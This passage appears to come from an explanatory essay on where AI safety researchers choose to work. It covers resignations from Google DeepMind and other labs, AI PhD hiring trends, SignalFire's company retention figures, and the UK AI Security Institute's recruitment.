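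Josh Engels was one of two researchers who left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time. He had enjoyed working there, but he joined METR and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). He said he did this because he thought the risks of superintelligence were so high. He has not published the offers, but both companies pay extremely well and METR can't offer shares, so his decision resembles the refusal in the last row of the first table. It is also better evidence of concern about safety than Zaremba's decision, because METR studies the risks of systems that other people build, while Zaremba was helping to found a laboratory that hoped to lead the field.

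Chughtai, who had worried about how companies use their safety staff, announced his own resignation on 14 September. He called on the companies to slow down, and planned to help more people work on preventing a catastrophe. Safety researchers who are frightened don't always leave. Hubinger is frightened too, but he stayed at Anthropic, apparently because he believes the company "is trying its best", as he wrote in the post quoted by CBS News. Hubinger and Engels seem to disagree less about the danger than about where they can help reduce it.

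### Hiring and retention figures

Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go to companies. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 40.9 percent took jobs in industry in 2011 and 41.6 percent went to universities. By 2022, industry's share had risen to 70.7 percent and universities' share had fallen to 20 percent.

When seven in ten graduates go into industry, an observer can usually infer little about any one of them from that choice. Industry may have had most of the jobs, compute and interesting problems. The figures also cover everyone with a PhD in AI, few of whom work on safety. "Industry" includes banks and small start-ups as well as frontier companies. The figures record only a graduate's first job, not whether she later left it for an institute.

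In its *State of Talent Report* (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire compared companies by the estimated share of employees who were still there after two years.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind's engineers the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. Engineers may have chosen Anthropic because it had the best reputation for safety, or because they expected to make money, since the company was growing very fast and its shares were rising in value. Either motive could explain why they joined and stayed. DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did.

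The estimates have other weaknesses. SignalFire uses public career profiles, which people update late or not at all. Anthropic was still small when those employees joined, so a few dozen departures would have changed its rate substantially. The figures predate the attacks and resignations of 2026, and they don't separate safety researchers from other employees. They also don't show why people stayed. If OpenAI's staff had carried out their threat to leave in November 2023, its retention rate would have fallen sharply, and observers would still disagree about the reason.

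Some people choose public bodies over companies. AISI has nearly 100 employees and has hired former staff of OpenAI and Google, according to La Nación's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de Gran Bretaña busca los peligros que acechan*. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, joined AISI after graduating from Harvard instead of going to a technology company in San Francisco. AISI also employs weapons inspectors, epidemiologists and people from the intelligence agencies. Frontier companies might never have tried to hire many of them.
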